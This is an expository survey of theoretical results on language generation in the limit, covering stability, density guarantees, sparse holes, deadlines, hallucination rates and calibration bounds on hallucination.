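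The generator can achieve approximate coverage by dropping the first t integers in the order 0, −1, 1, −2, 2, … from its output set at step t. If one integer is invalid, the generator eventually drops it. At every step it omits only finitely many valid integers, but its output set never stops changing.

No stable generator can do the same. Suppose the output set seems to have settled and contains 1,000, which is not yet among the examples. The adversary withholds 1,000 and shows everything else. If the generator never changes its output set, the target may be every integer except 1,000, and the set contains an invalid number forever. If the generator changes the set, the adversary shows 1,000 and withholds another member of the new set. If this repeats forever, the generator never stops changing its output set, so it is not stable. Kalavasis and colleagues use this argument to show that a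 stable generator cannot even achieve infinite coverage on this family.

For approximate coverage, they prove by a counting argument that stability is impossible on every collection that lacks ordinary tell-tale sets. Suppose the output set has stopped changing and omits a finite number s of the target's strings. Every smaller language that it approximately covers consists of the output set plus some of those s strings, so there are at most 2^s such languages. The adversary leads the generator through infinitely many different smaller languages, so the output set must eventually change.

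Stability matters because training a real model also ends with a fixed model, and Gold required his learner to settle on one answer. But requiring stability does not make every standard harder to meet. A generator that always draws on all of Z is stable and, on the second family, has at most one invalid number in its output set, so it meets the definition of exhaustive generation. A theorem by Kalavasis and colleagues lists stable exhaustive generation among the standards that need ordinary tell-tale sets. That is correct only if the output set may contain no invalid strings, as in an earlier version of Charikar and Pabbaraju's definition. The table follows the finer classification in Kalavasis and colleagues' paper, which allows finitely many invalid strings.

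Stability can also be easy to achieve where even approximate coverage is impossible, as on the original integer family. A generator can wait for the first example, say 3, and then always choose its outputs from the numbers above 3. It never makes an error and never changes its output set.

### The scope of the theorems

For an unidentifiable collection, the theorems of Kalavasis and colleagues rule out a generator that succeeds on every target in the collection. They do not rule out success on a particular target. For example, a generator that always draws from Z covers Z perfectly and fails only when the target is one of the L_i. Their informal summary of the main result, that a language model with breadth must hallucinate, is therefore too broad if taken literally.

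Identifiable collections, such as the L_i without Z, allow exact coverage, so the conflict does not arise in every collection. The theorems rule out a general method that achieves full coverage without lasting errors on all countable collections, although Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm does achieve validity on all of them. Most of these results also hold when a user supplies a prompt.

The strongest objection to reading these theorems as a general law is that they require almost complete coverage. Even approximate coverage allows only finitely many omissions from an infinite language. A generator that leaves out every thousandth valid string fails this standard, and so does one that produces only powers of two. Because the theorems don't distinguish between these failures, they don't show what share of the target language a generator must omit. Kalavasis and colleagues themselves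 left open how small that share can be for a given rate of hallucination.

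## The case that much can be covered without lasting error

Kleinberg and Wei measure coverage by *density*, the share of the target that a generator produces. This measure distinguishes leaving out every thousandth valid string from producing only powers of two, which is a much larger failure. In two 2025 papers, they showed that a generator can avoid lasting errors without this share falling towards zero. For every countable collection, a generator can make only finitely many errors and still produce at least half of the target. No generator could guarantee more, even if it knew the target from the start.

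### Upper and lower density

Put the strings of the target in a fixed order and count how many of the first N the generator ever outputs. This fraction may keep rising and falling as N grows. The *lower density* is the limit of its low points, and the *upper density* is the limit of its high points. If O is the set of all valid strings that the generator ever outputs and k_1, k_2, k_3, ... are the strings of the target in order, then

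lower density = lim inf (as N → ∞) of |O ∩ {k_1, ..., k_N}| / N,

and the upper density has lim sup in place of lim inf.

For example, suppose the target is the set of positive whole numbers, and a generator outputs the blocks 1–2, 3–6, 9–18, 27–54, 81–162 and so on, each running from 3^k to 2 · 3^k. It produces 126 of the first 162 numbers, or 78 percent. The next block starts at 243, so the share drops to 52 percent by 242. Over later blocks, the high points approach the upper density, 3/4, and the low points approach the lower density, 1/2. In similar examples, the upper density is close to one and the lower density is close to zero, so a guarantee about lower density is much stronger.

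Both measures depend on the order of the strings. The even numbers have density 1/2 among the positive integers in their usual order, but density 1 if the order puts longer and longer runs of even numbers between single odd ones (2, 1, 4, 6, 3, 8, 10, 12, 14, 5, ...). Kleinberg and Wei interpret the order as a ranking by importance or frequency, so strings far down the list matter little. Every candidate language must use the same ranking.

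Density measures how much of the target the generator outputs over an endless run, at one string per example. The impossibility theorems for full coverage concern what a generator could still produce if the examples stopped at a given step, so the two kinds of result are compatible. A generator that produces half of an infinite target can still omit infinitely many strings.

### Why half is the most a generator can guarantee

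Suppose the only candidate is the set of positive whole numbers, so the generator knows the target. It still gets no credit for repeating an example, so the adversary can limit its share by showing the smallest number that neither side has used. The adversary shows 1, the generator outputs 2, the adversary shows 3, the generator outputs 4, and so on. The adversary must eventually show the generator's numbers too, but it can do this at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which takes up very few of its turns. Of the first n numbers, the generator gets at most n/2 plus a term of order log n.

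The ceiling of 1/2 comes from taking turns, not from uncertainty about the target. Kleinberg and Wei note that if the generator may output C strings per example, the ceiling becomes C/(C + 1). With nine outputs per example, it is 90 percent.

### One guess for each refutation

The powers-of-two family shows how a generator can avoid narrowing its output. Its candidates are N (the positive whole numbers) and the sets P_n (the numbers from 1 to n and all multiples of 2^n). The output of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can have density zero when the target is N.

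A small change prevents this. The algorithm keeps a working candidate, which is the first one in the order P_2, P_1, P_3, P_4, ... that is consistent with the sample. (P_2 goes before P_1 because it lies inside it.) Normally the algorithm outputs the smallest unused member of its working candidate. But when an example rules that candidate out, it outputs the smallest unused number of any kind, as if the target were N. Here is the result on the sequence that led the original algorithm to output only powers of two:

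| Step | Example shown | Working candidate ruled out | New output | Original algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | None | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | None | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | P_2 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | P_3 | 6 | 16 |
| 6 | 5 | P_4 | 7 | 32 |
| 7 | 6 | P_5 | 9 | 64 |

From step 4 on, each example rules out the working candidate, which allows another guess from N. The new algorithm eventually produces every number except 1 and 3. It does equally well when the examples are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, without the repeated 1. Its share exceeds one half because this adversary does not try to show numbers before the generator produces them, and mostly shows numbers that the generator has already produced.

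If the target is P_5 instead, the algorithm makes at most three guesses from N, which may be wrong. The example 3 rules out P_1 and P_2, 4 rules out P_3, and 5 rules out P_4. No example from the target can rule out P_5, so from then on the algorithm outputs only members of P_5. If the target is N, every P_n is eventually ruled out and the guesses never stop, but they are all valid. The algorithm does not need to determine which case it is in. Kleinberg and Wei introduced the idea with a similar family, in which each candidate contains the numbers from 1 to k and all multiples of 100.

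A less helpful adversary can still take two numbers out of every three. Suppose the two sides have used every number up to some large c. The adversary shows c + 3, which rules out the working candidate, and the algorithm guesses c + 1. The adversary then shows c + 2. This fits the new working candidate, P_(c+3), so the algorithm gets no guess from N and has to output 2^(c+3), because every smaller member of P_(c+3) is already taken. The adversary then repeats these steps from c + 3. Guessing once per refutation therefore avoids density zero but does not reach one half.

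### Choosing where to guess from

In the powers-of-two family, an algorithm can always guess from N. This fails if the collection has more levels. Add the set E of even numbers and, for each P_n, the set formed by doubling its members. If the target is E, the examples will keep refuting these small doubled sets. An algorithm that responds to each refutation by guessing from N could output odd numbers infinitely often. To avoid this, it has to guess from E without knowing that E is the target.

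Kleinberg and Wei's first algorithm solves this with the nested chain of critical languages, of which the target eventually becomes a permanent member. When a new example rules out the lower part of the chain, the algorithm moves up to the smallest language in the previous chain that contains the example. The target contains every example, so the algorithm never has to move above it. The algorithm also either settles on the target or returns to it infinitely often. Any language directly below the target lacks some target string, and once examples have ruled out enough of these languages, the algorithm moves back up to the target.

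These returns make a high upper density fairly easy to achieve. Each time the algorithm moves up to a larger language, it can stay there until it has produced nearly half of that language's early strings. For every c below 1/2, the April 2025 paper gives an algorithm with upper density at least c. Lower density is harder because the algorithm can't tell when it has returned to the target, and the adversary can claim long stretches of strings between returns. The paper also proved that a lower density of 1/8 is possible for every countable collection, and suggested that the best achievable value was probably higher.

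In November 2025, Kleinberg and Wei's *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* raised the guarantee to 1/2 with a simpler argument. Their algorithm lists the candidates consistent with the sample and forms a chain of sets: the first candidate, the intersection of the first two, the intersection of the first three, and so on. It generates from one set in this chain, its working set. At each step it moves down by at most one level, and only if the next set is infinite. When an example breaks the chain, the algorithm moves back up to the last infinite set above the break.

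Moving down one level at a time makes it possible to match each string that the adversary claims first with something the generator has already produced:

1. Suppose the adversary shows a string w that was in the working set. The generator could have output w one step earlier, so it must have output some smaller string instead. ("Smaller" here means earlier in the ranking.)
2. Suppose w was not in the working set. The algorithm then moves up to a larger set that contains w. It must have passed through this set on the way down, when w was still available, so it output a smaller string then.

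Each rule pairs different strings with different outputs, but the same output may be paired with one string under each rule. The generator therefore has at least one earlier output for every two strings that the adversary claims, apart from finitely many exceptions at the start, so it gets at least a third of the target.

To reach one half, the algorithm sets aside a growing reserve of strings, which Kleinberg and Wei call a *pod*. At step t it adds t unused strings from the larger of its two latest working sets and then outputs the smallest string in reserve. Each string that the adversary claims from outside the reserves can be matched with a whole pod of smaller strings, so such losses become negligible as the pods grow. For strings inside the reserves, the two sides take turns. Whenever the adversary claims one first, the generator's previous output was a smaller one, so the generator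 gets at least half of these strings.

The reserves do not cause lasting errors. After some finite time, every working set lies inside the target, so every new pod is valid. Only finitely many invalid strings can be left in reserve from before then.

This settles the question that Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open, if breadth means a share of a ranked list. An adversary could take half of the list even from a generator that already knew the target, and requiring validity reduces the generator's share no further. But the result concerns what is possible in principle, because Kleinberg and Wei place no limit on computation and their algorithm needs to know whether intersections of infinite languages are infinite.

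### When the examples cover only part of the target

So far the adversary has had to show every target string eventually. Real training data leaves out many valid texts, so Kleinberg and Wei also study *partial enumeration*, where the adversary chooses any infinite part of the target and shows only that. A generator can still avoid lasting errors on every countable collection. If the part shown has lower density α in the target, the generator can guarantee that its output has lower density at least α/2 in the target.

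No generator can guarantee more. Suppose the two candidate targets are the set of positive even numbers and the set of all positive whole numbers, and the adversary shows only even numbers. The target may be the even numbers, so an eventually valid generator must stop outputting odd ones. The adversary can also show half of the even numbers before the generator outputs them. If the target is the set of all positive whole numbers, α is 1/2 and the generator has covered only a quarter of the target.

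Partial enumeration is also the reason to use intersections. Suppose each candidate is the set of all whole numbers except one, the target lacks some odd number z, and the adversary shows only even numbers. No algorithm can work out z from these examples, so none can reliably name a candidate that lies inside the target. But an algorithm that keeps intersecting more candidates excludes more numbers, and eventually excludes z.

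The coverage guarantee weakens as the examples become less representative. If they make up a vanishing share of the target, α is zero, and the theorem still guarantees valid output but does not guarantee any coverage.

### Broad output from narrow hypotheses

A generator that names a candidate at each step could be broad by producing a large share of the target over time, or by naming candidates that themselves contain a large share of it. Kleinberg and Wei proved that the second kind of breadth is sometimes impossible to maintain.

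On the powers-of-two family, the adversary can show the numbers from 1 to 5 and then multiples of 32. The target may be P_5, so an algorithm that eventually names only candidates inside the target must at some point name P_5, which has density 1/32 in N. The adversary then shows all the missing numbers up to some much larger n, continues with multiples of 2^n, and waits until the algorithm names P_n. If the adversary repeats this forever, it enumerates N, and the algorithm names candidates of ever smaller density infinitely often, even though the target was N throughout.

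Kleinberg and Wei's algorithm also chooses N itself as its hypothesis infinitely often. The density of its hypotheses therefore varies between 1 and values close to zero, and no algorithm of this kind can avoid the low densities. Its outputs can still cover a large share of the target, because each time it returns to N, it adds strings that the low-density hypotheses don't contain.

Kleinberg and Wei compare the named candidate to a language model's internal representation, and the outputs to what users see. The comparison also points to a weakness in the guarantee of one half, which holds over an endless run in which new examples keep correcting the generator. If the examples stop while the working candidate is sparse, a generator that draws only on that candidate covers very little from then on. The theorem does not rule this out, and the generator receives no signal indicating a better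 time to stop.

### Sparse holes

A generator can also cover a large share of the valid outputs and still leave large gaps. Take the positive whole numbers and remove those from 2^k to 2^k + k, for every k. Only 210 of the first million numbers are missing, and the remaining set has lower density 1. But the gaps keep growing, and the one that starts at 2^1000 contains 1,001 consecutive numbers. If neighbouring strings are texts on the same topic, a generator with these gaps would miss whole topics.

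In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) therefore use a stricter measure, the *lower Banach density*. It is the limit, as n grows, of the smallest share that the generator produces of any n consecutive target strings. A *sparse hole* is a large region of the target in which the generator produces almost nothing. If the lower Banach density is zero, there are arbitrarily large sparse holes.

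Always outputting the smallest available string can leave such holes even if the target is known to be N. While the generator is outputting small numbers, the adversary can present a thousand consecutive, much larger numbers as examples. A generator that knows the target can prevent this by grouping the numbers into pairs, 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and so on. When the adversary presents one number of a pair and the generator has output neither, the generator outputs the other. This way it covers about half of every long window.

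When the target is unknown, the other member of the pair may be invalid. The July 2026 paper proves that for some countable collections, every eventually valid generator has lower Banach density zero on some target. No eventually valid method can avoid these holes on every target in such a collection, whereas the narrowing of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm is specific to that algorithm.

A simple collection is enough to force them. Let the candidates be all infinite sets of positive whole numbers that eventually repeat with a fixed period, let the target be N, and suppose the adversary wants to claim three consecutive numbers:

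1. It shows examples as if the target had no multiples of 3 beyond some point. An eventually valid generator must at some stage stop outputting those multiples, and it cannot resume while the examples still fit this smaller candidate.
2. It then shows examples as if, further out, the numbers one above a multiple of 3 were missing too, until the generator avoids those as well.
3. It picks three consecutive numbers far beyond everything used so far, say 3001, 3002 and 3003, and shows 3002. The generator still has to avoid 3001 and 3003.
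4. It shows 3001. Other numbers one above a multiple of 3 are now safe to output, but 3001 is taken, and 3003 is still not safe.
5. It shows 3003, which completes the hole.

If the period is n instead of 3, the same method clears a window of n numbers. The adversary can repeat this for larger and larger n and fill in the remaining numbers along the way, so it still enumerates N. All these candidates are regular languages when the numbers are written in binary, so holes can be forced even in simple collections.

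### The exact cost of a chain of candidates

A later paper, *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), gives the exact optimum for strings arranged along a line. Kleinberg and Wei consider a chain of ever smaller candidates inside the target, K = L_0 ⊋ L_1 ⊋ ... ⊋ L_r. The chain divides K into *layers*. Each layer contains the strings in one candidate but not the next, and the last layer is L_r itself. In the example above, each layer contains one number from the window.

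The adversary can make a layer unsafe until it shows a string from it, so it always gets the first one. If a window J contains m strings from a layer, the generator can secure only half of m, rounded down. Its share of the window is therefore

p = (1/|J|) · Σ ⌊|D_i ∩ J| / 2⌋,

where the sum runs over the layers D_i. Suppose the window contains 12 strings. If they all belong to one layer, the generator can secure 6. Four layers of three strings leave it with 4, and twelve layers of one string leave it with nothing. But six layers of two strings again give it 6, so a long chain does not have to be costly.

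Sometimes a finite set of target strings rules out every harmful chain, because no such chain has a smallest candidate that contains the whole set. The adversary can't use a harmful chain once those strings have appeared. If no finite set does this, the adversary can always find another harmful chain. Kleinberg and Wei use this distinction to define a number b(K) for each target K, calculated from the candidate collection alone. They prove that b(K) is the highest lower Banach density that any eventually valid generator can guarantee on K. A single generator achieves b(K) for every target K in the collection. Every value from 0 to 1/2 occurs for some target in some collection.

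Angluin's tell-tale sets help show when the optimum is 1/2. Consider a procedure that removes every candidate that has a tell-tale set. Some of the remaining candidates may now have one, because the smaller candidates that prevented it are gone, so the procedure removes these too and continues in rounds. The number of rounds corresponds to the *Cantor–Bendixson rank* in topology. The July paper proved that if the whole collection disappears after finitely many rounds, a generator can cover half of every long window, in the limit. The later paper shows that it is enough for each candidate to disappear after finitely many rounds, even if no fixed number of rounds removes them all.

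Full coverage without lasting error is impossible on the integer family, but two rounds of removal eliminate every set in it. The first round removes every L_i, because each has a tell-tale set, and the second removes Z, because it is then the only set left. A generator can therefore cover half of Z or of any L_i without leaving large stretches sparsely covered. The collection of eventually repeating sets, however, never loses a member, because any finite sample from one of its sets also fits a smaller set in the collection that lacks just one number outside the sample.

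### Conflicts between targets in two or more dimensions

Language models represent a text as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Kleinberg and Wei model this by placing strings on a grid with two or more coordinates. A window is then a box with sides parallel to the axes, and a sparse hole is a large box in which the generator produces almost none of the target strings.

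Boxes can be long and thin, and they overlap in many directions, so pairing neighbours no longer works. Kleinberg and Wei construct a target on which an adversary can force a lower Banach density of zero even if the generator knows the target. This failure comes from geometry alone, so to separate it from the problem of learning, they exclude boxes that contain very few target strings for their size. For collections of finite rank, a generator can then guarantee any share below 1/2. Kleinberg and Wei later showed that a generator may be unable to guarantee exactly 1/2, even when it knows the target is the whole grid.

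*Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* also finds that one generator may be unable to achieve the best guarantee for every possible target. The paper constructs a collection with a special candidate K_0. One eventually valid generator guarantees a lower Banach density of at least 1/4 on K_0, and another guarantees 1/2 on every other candidate. But if a single generator guarantees x on K_0 and y on all the others, then x + y ≤ 1/2. A generator that guarantees 1/2 on the others therefore has no guarantee on K_0, and one that guarantees 1/4 on K_0 can guarantee at most 1/4 on the others.

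Roughly, the generator gets one useful output from each small square of four strings. It can use that output to fill horizontal boxes, which matter for one target, or vertical boxes, which matter for another. It must choose before the examples reveal which target is the real one, so the generator's designer must decide which possible targets matter more.

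## The case that rare errors buy coverage

The guarantee of one half holds for generators whose errors eventually stop. Three papers from mid-2026 study generators whose errors may go on forever, as long as they become rare. In two of them, allowing these errors makes it possible to guarantee coverage that no eventually valid generator can. The third describes collections where no amount of error improves coverage.

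### Errors that never end but become rare

Suppose a generator outputs an invalid string at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and a new valid string at every other step. Its errors never end, so it is not eventually valid. But it makes only 9 errors in its first thousand outputs and 19 in its first million, so its *hallucination rate*, the share of its outputs so far that are invalid, falls towards zero. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) uses this example to distinguish eventual validity from a hallucination rate that falls to zero.

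Eventual validity allows only finitely many errors, but it sets no limit on how many. An eventually valid generator may get its first billion outputs wrong, while the generator above would have made 29 errors by then. For a reader who sees only a finite amount of output, a guarantee that errors will end at some unknown point is not obviously more useful than a guarantee that they will keep getting rarer. The second guarantee has a similar weakness, because an error rate that vanishes in the limit can stay high for any finite time. Still, allowing a vanishing error rate is a small concession compared with the lasting error rate that *calibration*, the agreement between a model's probabilities and the frequencies in its data, can force on a language model.

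Strauss and colleagues describe the trade with two terms from information retrieval. For finite sets, *precision* is the share of the outputs that are valid, and *recall* is the share of the valid items that the outputs include. For infinite sets both fractions become infinity over infinity, so they take limits instead. Recall is then the lower density under another name. If T is the target and G_n the set of strings generated by step n, then

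precision = lim inf (as n → ∞) of |G_n ∩ T| / |G_n|.

A third measure, *tail precision*, depends only on the newest outputs. For a generator that adds one new string per step, tail precision is 1 if the errors eventually stop and 0 if they don't. The generator with an error at each power of two therefore has precision 1 and tail precision 0.

Precision is measured over strings in the order the generator produces them, while recall uses the target's ranking and ignores how late a string arrives. A generator can therefore delay its risky outputs until they hardly affect precision, and those that turn out to be valid still count fully toward recall.

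### Strings that the adversary never shows

The algorithm of Strauss and colleagues uses this freedom. At most steps it runs a version of Kleinberg and Wei's algorithm, which eventually stops making errors. At rare steps, such as the powers of two, it explores by going through a fixed list of all possible strings and outputting the first one that neither side has used.

Kleinberg and Wei's example of partial enumeration shows how much coverage a generator can gain by allowing rare errors. The adversary shows only even numbers. If the target is the set of all positive whole numbers, an eventually valid generator can guarantee covering at most a quarter of it. The exploring generator eventually outputs every odd number, so it covers at least half. If the target is instead the set of even numbers, its odd guesses are errors, but only 19 of its first million outputs are exploratory.

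In general, let α be the lower density of the examples in the target and β their upper density. The exploring generator has precision 1 and recall of at least

max(1 − β, α/3),

while the best guarantee for an eventually valid generator is α/2. If the adversary shows only one percent of the target, the guarantee rises from half a percent to 99 percent. The term 1 − β comes from exploration, which reaches every string the adversary withholds. The term α/3 comes from the other steps. It is lower than α/2 because the adversary shows an extra string during each exploratory step, and the proof allows for such an extra string every time. Strauss and colleagues note that the two terms cannot simply be added, since both kinds of step might produce only withheld strings.

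When the examples cover a steady share of the target, so that α equals β, exploring gives a better guarantee than the original algorithm if that share is below two thirds and a worse one if it is above. If the adversary eventually shows the whole target, allowing errors does not improve the guarantee, because bolder guessing earns no credit for strings the adversary has already shown.

Relaxing the rule that every output must be new helps much more. Strauss and colleagues point out that a real system sometimes has to repeat its training data, for example when it quotes a source. They let a fixed share of outputs, however small, repeat earlier examples. The table gives the recall a generator can guarantee in each case, with precision 1 throughout.

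| What the examples cover | Repeats of examples | Recall if errors must end | Recall if errors may continue at a vanishing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole target | None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The whole target | A fixed share of outputs | 1 | 1 |
| Part of the target | None | α/2 | max(1 − β, α/3) |
| Part of the target | A fixed share of outputs | α | 1 |

Suppose one output in a hundred may repeat an example the generator has been shown. If the examples cover the whole target, the generator can use every hundredth step to output an example it has not yet produced. It eventually covers everything, with no lasting errors. If the examples leave part of the target out, repeats alone cover only the part shown. The generator must also explore, for instance by using steps 100, 200, 400, 800 and so on to output the next string, from a list of all strings, that it has not already output.

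Precision 1 and recall 1 together are a much weaker guarantee than full coverage without lasting error, which is impossible for many collections. A generator that works through a list of all strings eventually outputs every invalid string along with every valid one, and its precision is 1 only because its exploratory steps become increasingly rare. The schedule above is also unworkable in practice, since its fifty-first exploratory step is step 100 · 2^50, which is more than 10^17.

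### Why eventually valid generators miss their deadlines

*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) gives no credit for strings that arrive too late. It assumes that strings are ranked by plausibility or simplicity, and it gives the i-th string of the target a deadline, step D(i). If D(i) = i², the tenth string must appear by step 100 and the thousandth by step 1,000,000. *Timely density* is lower density counting only the strings that meet their deadlines. Kleinberg and Wei's guarantee of one half corresponds to having no deadlines.

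That guarantee fails when there are deadlines. Ganju and colleagues prove that for some collections, every eventually valid generator has timely density zero on some target, no matter how generous the deadlines are.

One of their examples uses a chain of sparse languages. Let Q_j contain every number from 1 to 2^(j+1) − 1 and, beyond that, only powers of two. Q_3, for instance, is {1, 2, ..., 15, 16, 32, 64, ...}. Each Q_j lies inside the next, and together they make up N, the set of positive whole numbers, yet each has density zero in N. The collection consists of N and all the Q_j. Suppose the deadlines are i² and the examples so far all belong to Q_3:

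1. The target may be Q_3, so an eventually valid generator must at some point stop producing anything else. Say it outputs 50 numbers outside Q_3 before it does.
2. The adversary keeps showing members of Q_3 until step 10^12, when the deadlines for the first million numbers have passed. Q_3 contains only 31 of those numbers, so the generator has produced at most 81 of the million on time.
3. The adversary then shows the missing numbers up to 31, moves on to Q_4, and waits until the punctual share is smaller still.

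As this continues, the punctual share falls towards zero and the adversary eventually shows every number, so the target is N. A later deadline only makes the adversary wait longer. Without deadlines, the generator could return to N after each stage and fill in the strings it had missed, as Kleinberg and Wei's algorithm does, but with deadlines those strings would come too late to count.

The generator can still do well at isolated moments, but it cannot keep its share high between them. Ganju and colleagues construct an eventually valid generator with a timely *upper* density of one half, even when the i-th string is due at step i.

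The attack also requires a target without a tell-tale set, such as N here. If every candidate has one, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm eventually settles on the target and can then output its first unused string at every step. This covers half of the target on time, with no lasting errors, under any deadline that grows faster than linearly.

### The number of errors that a deadline requires

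Timely coverage becomes possible again if the hallucination rate only has to fall to zero. Ganju and colleagues give a randomized algorithm that reaches a timely density of one half on every countable collection, for any deadline that grows faster than linearly.

They also work out how many errors this takes. Let H(t) be the expected hallucination rate after t steps, and let D⁻¹(t) be the rank of the string that is just due at step t. The rate can be anything in the range

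D⁻¹(t)/t ≪ H(t) ≪ 1,

where ≪ means that the left side becomes negligible compared with the right as t grows. The right-hand part just requires the rate to vanish.

The left-hand part comes from the chain. By step t, about D⁻¹(t) strings are due. As long as the examples fit Q_3, nearly all of these strings lie outside Q_3, and producing any that do is an error if Q_3 is the target. To have produced a fixed share of the due strings by step t in case the target is N, the generator must therefore risk a number of errors proportional to D⁻¹(t). If its errors become negligible next to D⁻¹(t), its timely density is zero.

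For D(i) = i², D⁻¹(t) is √t, so the threshold for the rate is 1/√t. That corresponds to about 1,000 errors in the first million outputs and about a million in the first 10^12. Neither theorem covers a generator whose errors stay at a constant multiple of √t, so these figures are orders of magnitude. Other deadlines give other thresholds:

| Deadline for the i-th string | Strings due by step 1,000,000 | Threshold for the hallucination rate at that step |
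|---|---|---|
| 10i | 100,000 | 10% |
| i^1.5 | 10,000 | 1% |
| i² | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| i³ | 100 | 0.01% |
| 2^i | About 20 | 0.002% |

In the first row, the threshold stays at 10 percent forever. A generator whose hallucination rate vanishes eventually falls below any fixed threshold, so it cannot meet linear deadlines. A generator that makes one error at each power of two makes 19 errors in a million steps, far too few for a deadline of i². This schedule comes close to the threshold only when the deadlines are about as loose as 2^i.

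The algorithm mostly copies the output of Kleinberg and Wei's generator. At rare random steps, it instead picks one of the first C candidates at random and outputs that candidate's first unused string. C grows slowly without limit, so the first C candidates eventually include the target. The algorithm makes about 10C such guesses between one deadline and the next, and about ten of them are drawn from the target. That is enough for nearly every string due by each deadline to have appeared, either as an output or as an example. The generator still gets credit for only half, because the adversary can present the rest as examples first.

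Because of the constants, the algorithm can make more errors than the threshold suggests. With deadlines of i² and five candidates in the pool, it makes about 50,000 guesses in its first million steps. Most of these may be wrong, so errors could make up as much as five percent of its output, compared with a theoretical threshold of 0.1 percent. The algorithm also can't consider a target far down the list until the pool is large enough to include it.

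Ganju and colleagues call hallucination "a necessary ingredient" for breadth that respects a preference for plausible strings. They have proved that it is necessary for timely breadth on collections that contain such a chain.

### Collections where more errors do not help

Every countable collection allows an eventually valid generator with a density of one half. If the adversary shows the whole target and there are no deadlines, tolerating more errors can therefore make a difference only on uncountable collections, which are too large to fit on a numbered list. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies such collections.

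The first collection comes from an infinite tree in which every node has two children and a node at depth d holds d strings of its own. Each infinite path down from the root is a candidate language, made up of all the strings at its nodes. Once the adversary shows one string from a node, the others at that node are valid too, so the generator has safe outputs until the adversary shows the last of them. The generator must then guess which branch the path follows, and the adversary, which has not yet fixed the rest of the path, takes the other one. After a thousand nodes, the adversary has forced 1,000 errors in 500,500 steps, a rate of about 0.2 percent that keeps falling. Errors on this collection can therefore become vanishingly rare, but no generator can stop making them altogether.

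By varying the tree, Panigrahi and colleagues construct, for every rate β above 0 and up to 1, a collection on which β is the lowest hallucination rate any generator can achieve in the limit. For β = 1, the collection consists of all infinite sets of positive whole numbers. The adversary can always show a number larger than any that either side has used, and the target is the set of numbers it shows, so the generator never produces a valid output.

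For coverage, the key example is the collection of all sets that contain every power of two. A generator that outputs only powers of two never makes an error, but it may cover a vanishing share of the target. Guessing other numbers does not help, because the adversary can leave those guesses out of the target. It alternates between showing the next power of two and the smallest other number that neither side has used, and the target is again the set of all numbers it shows. If the generator guesses 7 before the adversary has shown it, for example, 7 is never in the target. All the generator's valid outputs are therefore powers of two, and its coverage is zero at any rate of error.

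Panigrahi and colleagues extend this to every combination of a hallucination rate β above zero and a coverage density α up to 1/2. For each pair, there is a collection on which a generator can achieve both values at once but cannot improve either, even by making the other worse.

These results first allow a generator to repeat outputs, which could make its hallucination rate misleadingly low. A generator that repeats one valid string 99 times between new invalid ones has a hallucination rate of one percent, although nearly all its distinct outputs are invalid. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore prove both hierarchies again for generators that never repeat a string.

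There are only countably many computer programs, so the languages that some program can recognise form a countable collection. In principle, an eventually valid generator exists for that collection. The impossibility results for uncountable collections therefore depend on including target languages that no program can recognise, so it is fair to question how much these collections matter.

### When an error is worth making

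In the cases where errors help, the same output is an error under one possible target and adds coverage under another. For example, an odd number is an error if the target is the even numbers, but the generator needs it for full coverage if the target is all whole numbers. The generator keeps making errors when the target is small so that it can cover the target when it is large.

Guessing at the risk of rare errors is worthwhile only if waiting for more examples would reduce coverage. It would when the adversary will never show the missing strings, as in the results of Strauss and colleagues, or when the generator must produce those strings soon, as in the results of Ganju and colleagues. Otherwise, a generator on a countable collection loses nothing by waiting until the examples show which strings are valid. The guesses must also have some chance of being right, which they don't if the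 adversary can remove each guessed string from the target.

Panigrahi and colleagues do not know whether any collection in their setting, where the whole target is shown and there are no deadlines, lets a generator raise its density by making more errors. None of the three papers addresses whether rare errors could close the sparse holes that Kleinberg and Wei found in the output of eventually valid generators.

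How much an error matters also depends on what kind of error it is. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) models mathematics as two nested languages, the provable statements and the valuable ones among them. A proof checker can recognise provable statements, but the generator has to learn from examples which ones are valuable. The generator can use the checker to discard every unprovable guess before anyone sees it, so the remaining errors are correct theorems that aren't valuable.

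## The case that errors come from guessing and that abstaining avoids them

Under the theorems on full coverage, a generator fails if it could ever produce an invalid string, however unlikely. But a language model assigns a probability to every text, and a model that gives all invalid texts a combined probability of one in a billion will hardly ever produce any of them. The statistical account of hallucination therefore concerns how often a model produces falsehoods. On this account, a model cannot both avoid errors and reproduce the distribution of its training data, but it can avoid errors by answering "I don't know".

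### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, study arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, such as where a certain person had lunch last Tuesday and what they ate. They assume that the training data consists of n randomly drawn documents, that each document states at most one such fact, and that everything in the data is true. False statements of this kind far outnumber true ones, and nothing in the data indicates which of the statements that don't appear in it are true.

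Under these assumptions, the following bound holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 · (facts / falsehoods) − 7/√n.

The hallucination rate here is the probability that an output the model generates without a prompt is false. The *monofact rate* is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n.

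Miscalibration is measured over groups of statements to which the model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if its total probability for each group matches how often new documents state something from that group. Miscalibration is the distance from this ideal, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The share of facts seen once matters because it estimates the *missing mass*, the probability that the next document will state a fact absent from the training data. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. It works because, if we remove one document from the training data, its fact is new to the remaining documents exactly when none of them states it. So if 20 percent of the documents state such a fact, about 20 percent of future documents should also state a new one.

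A calibrated model must then assign about 20 percent of its probability to statements outside its data. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of that 20 percent goes to falsehoods. With a million documents and a million falsehoods for every fact, the last two terms of the bound are 0.03 and 0.7 percentage points, so at least 19.3 percent of a perfectly calibrated model's outputs are false. A miscalibration of 0.05 lowers the bound to 14.3 percent.

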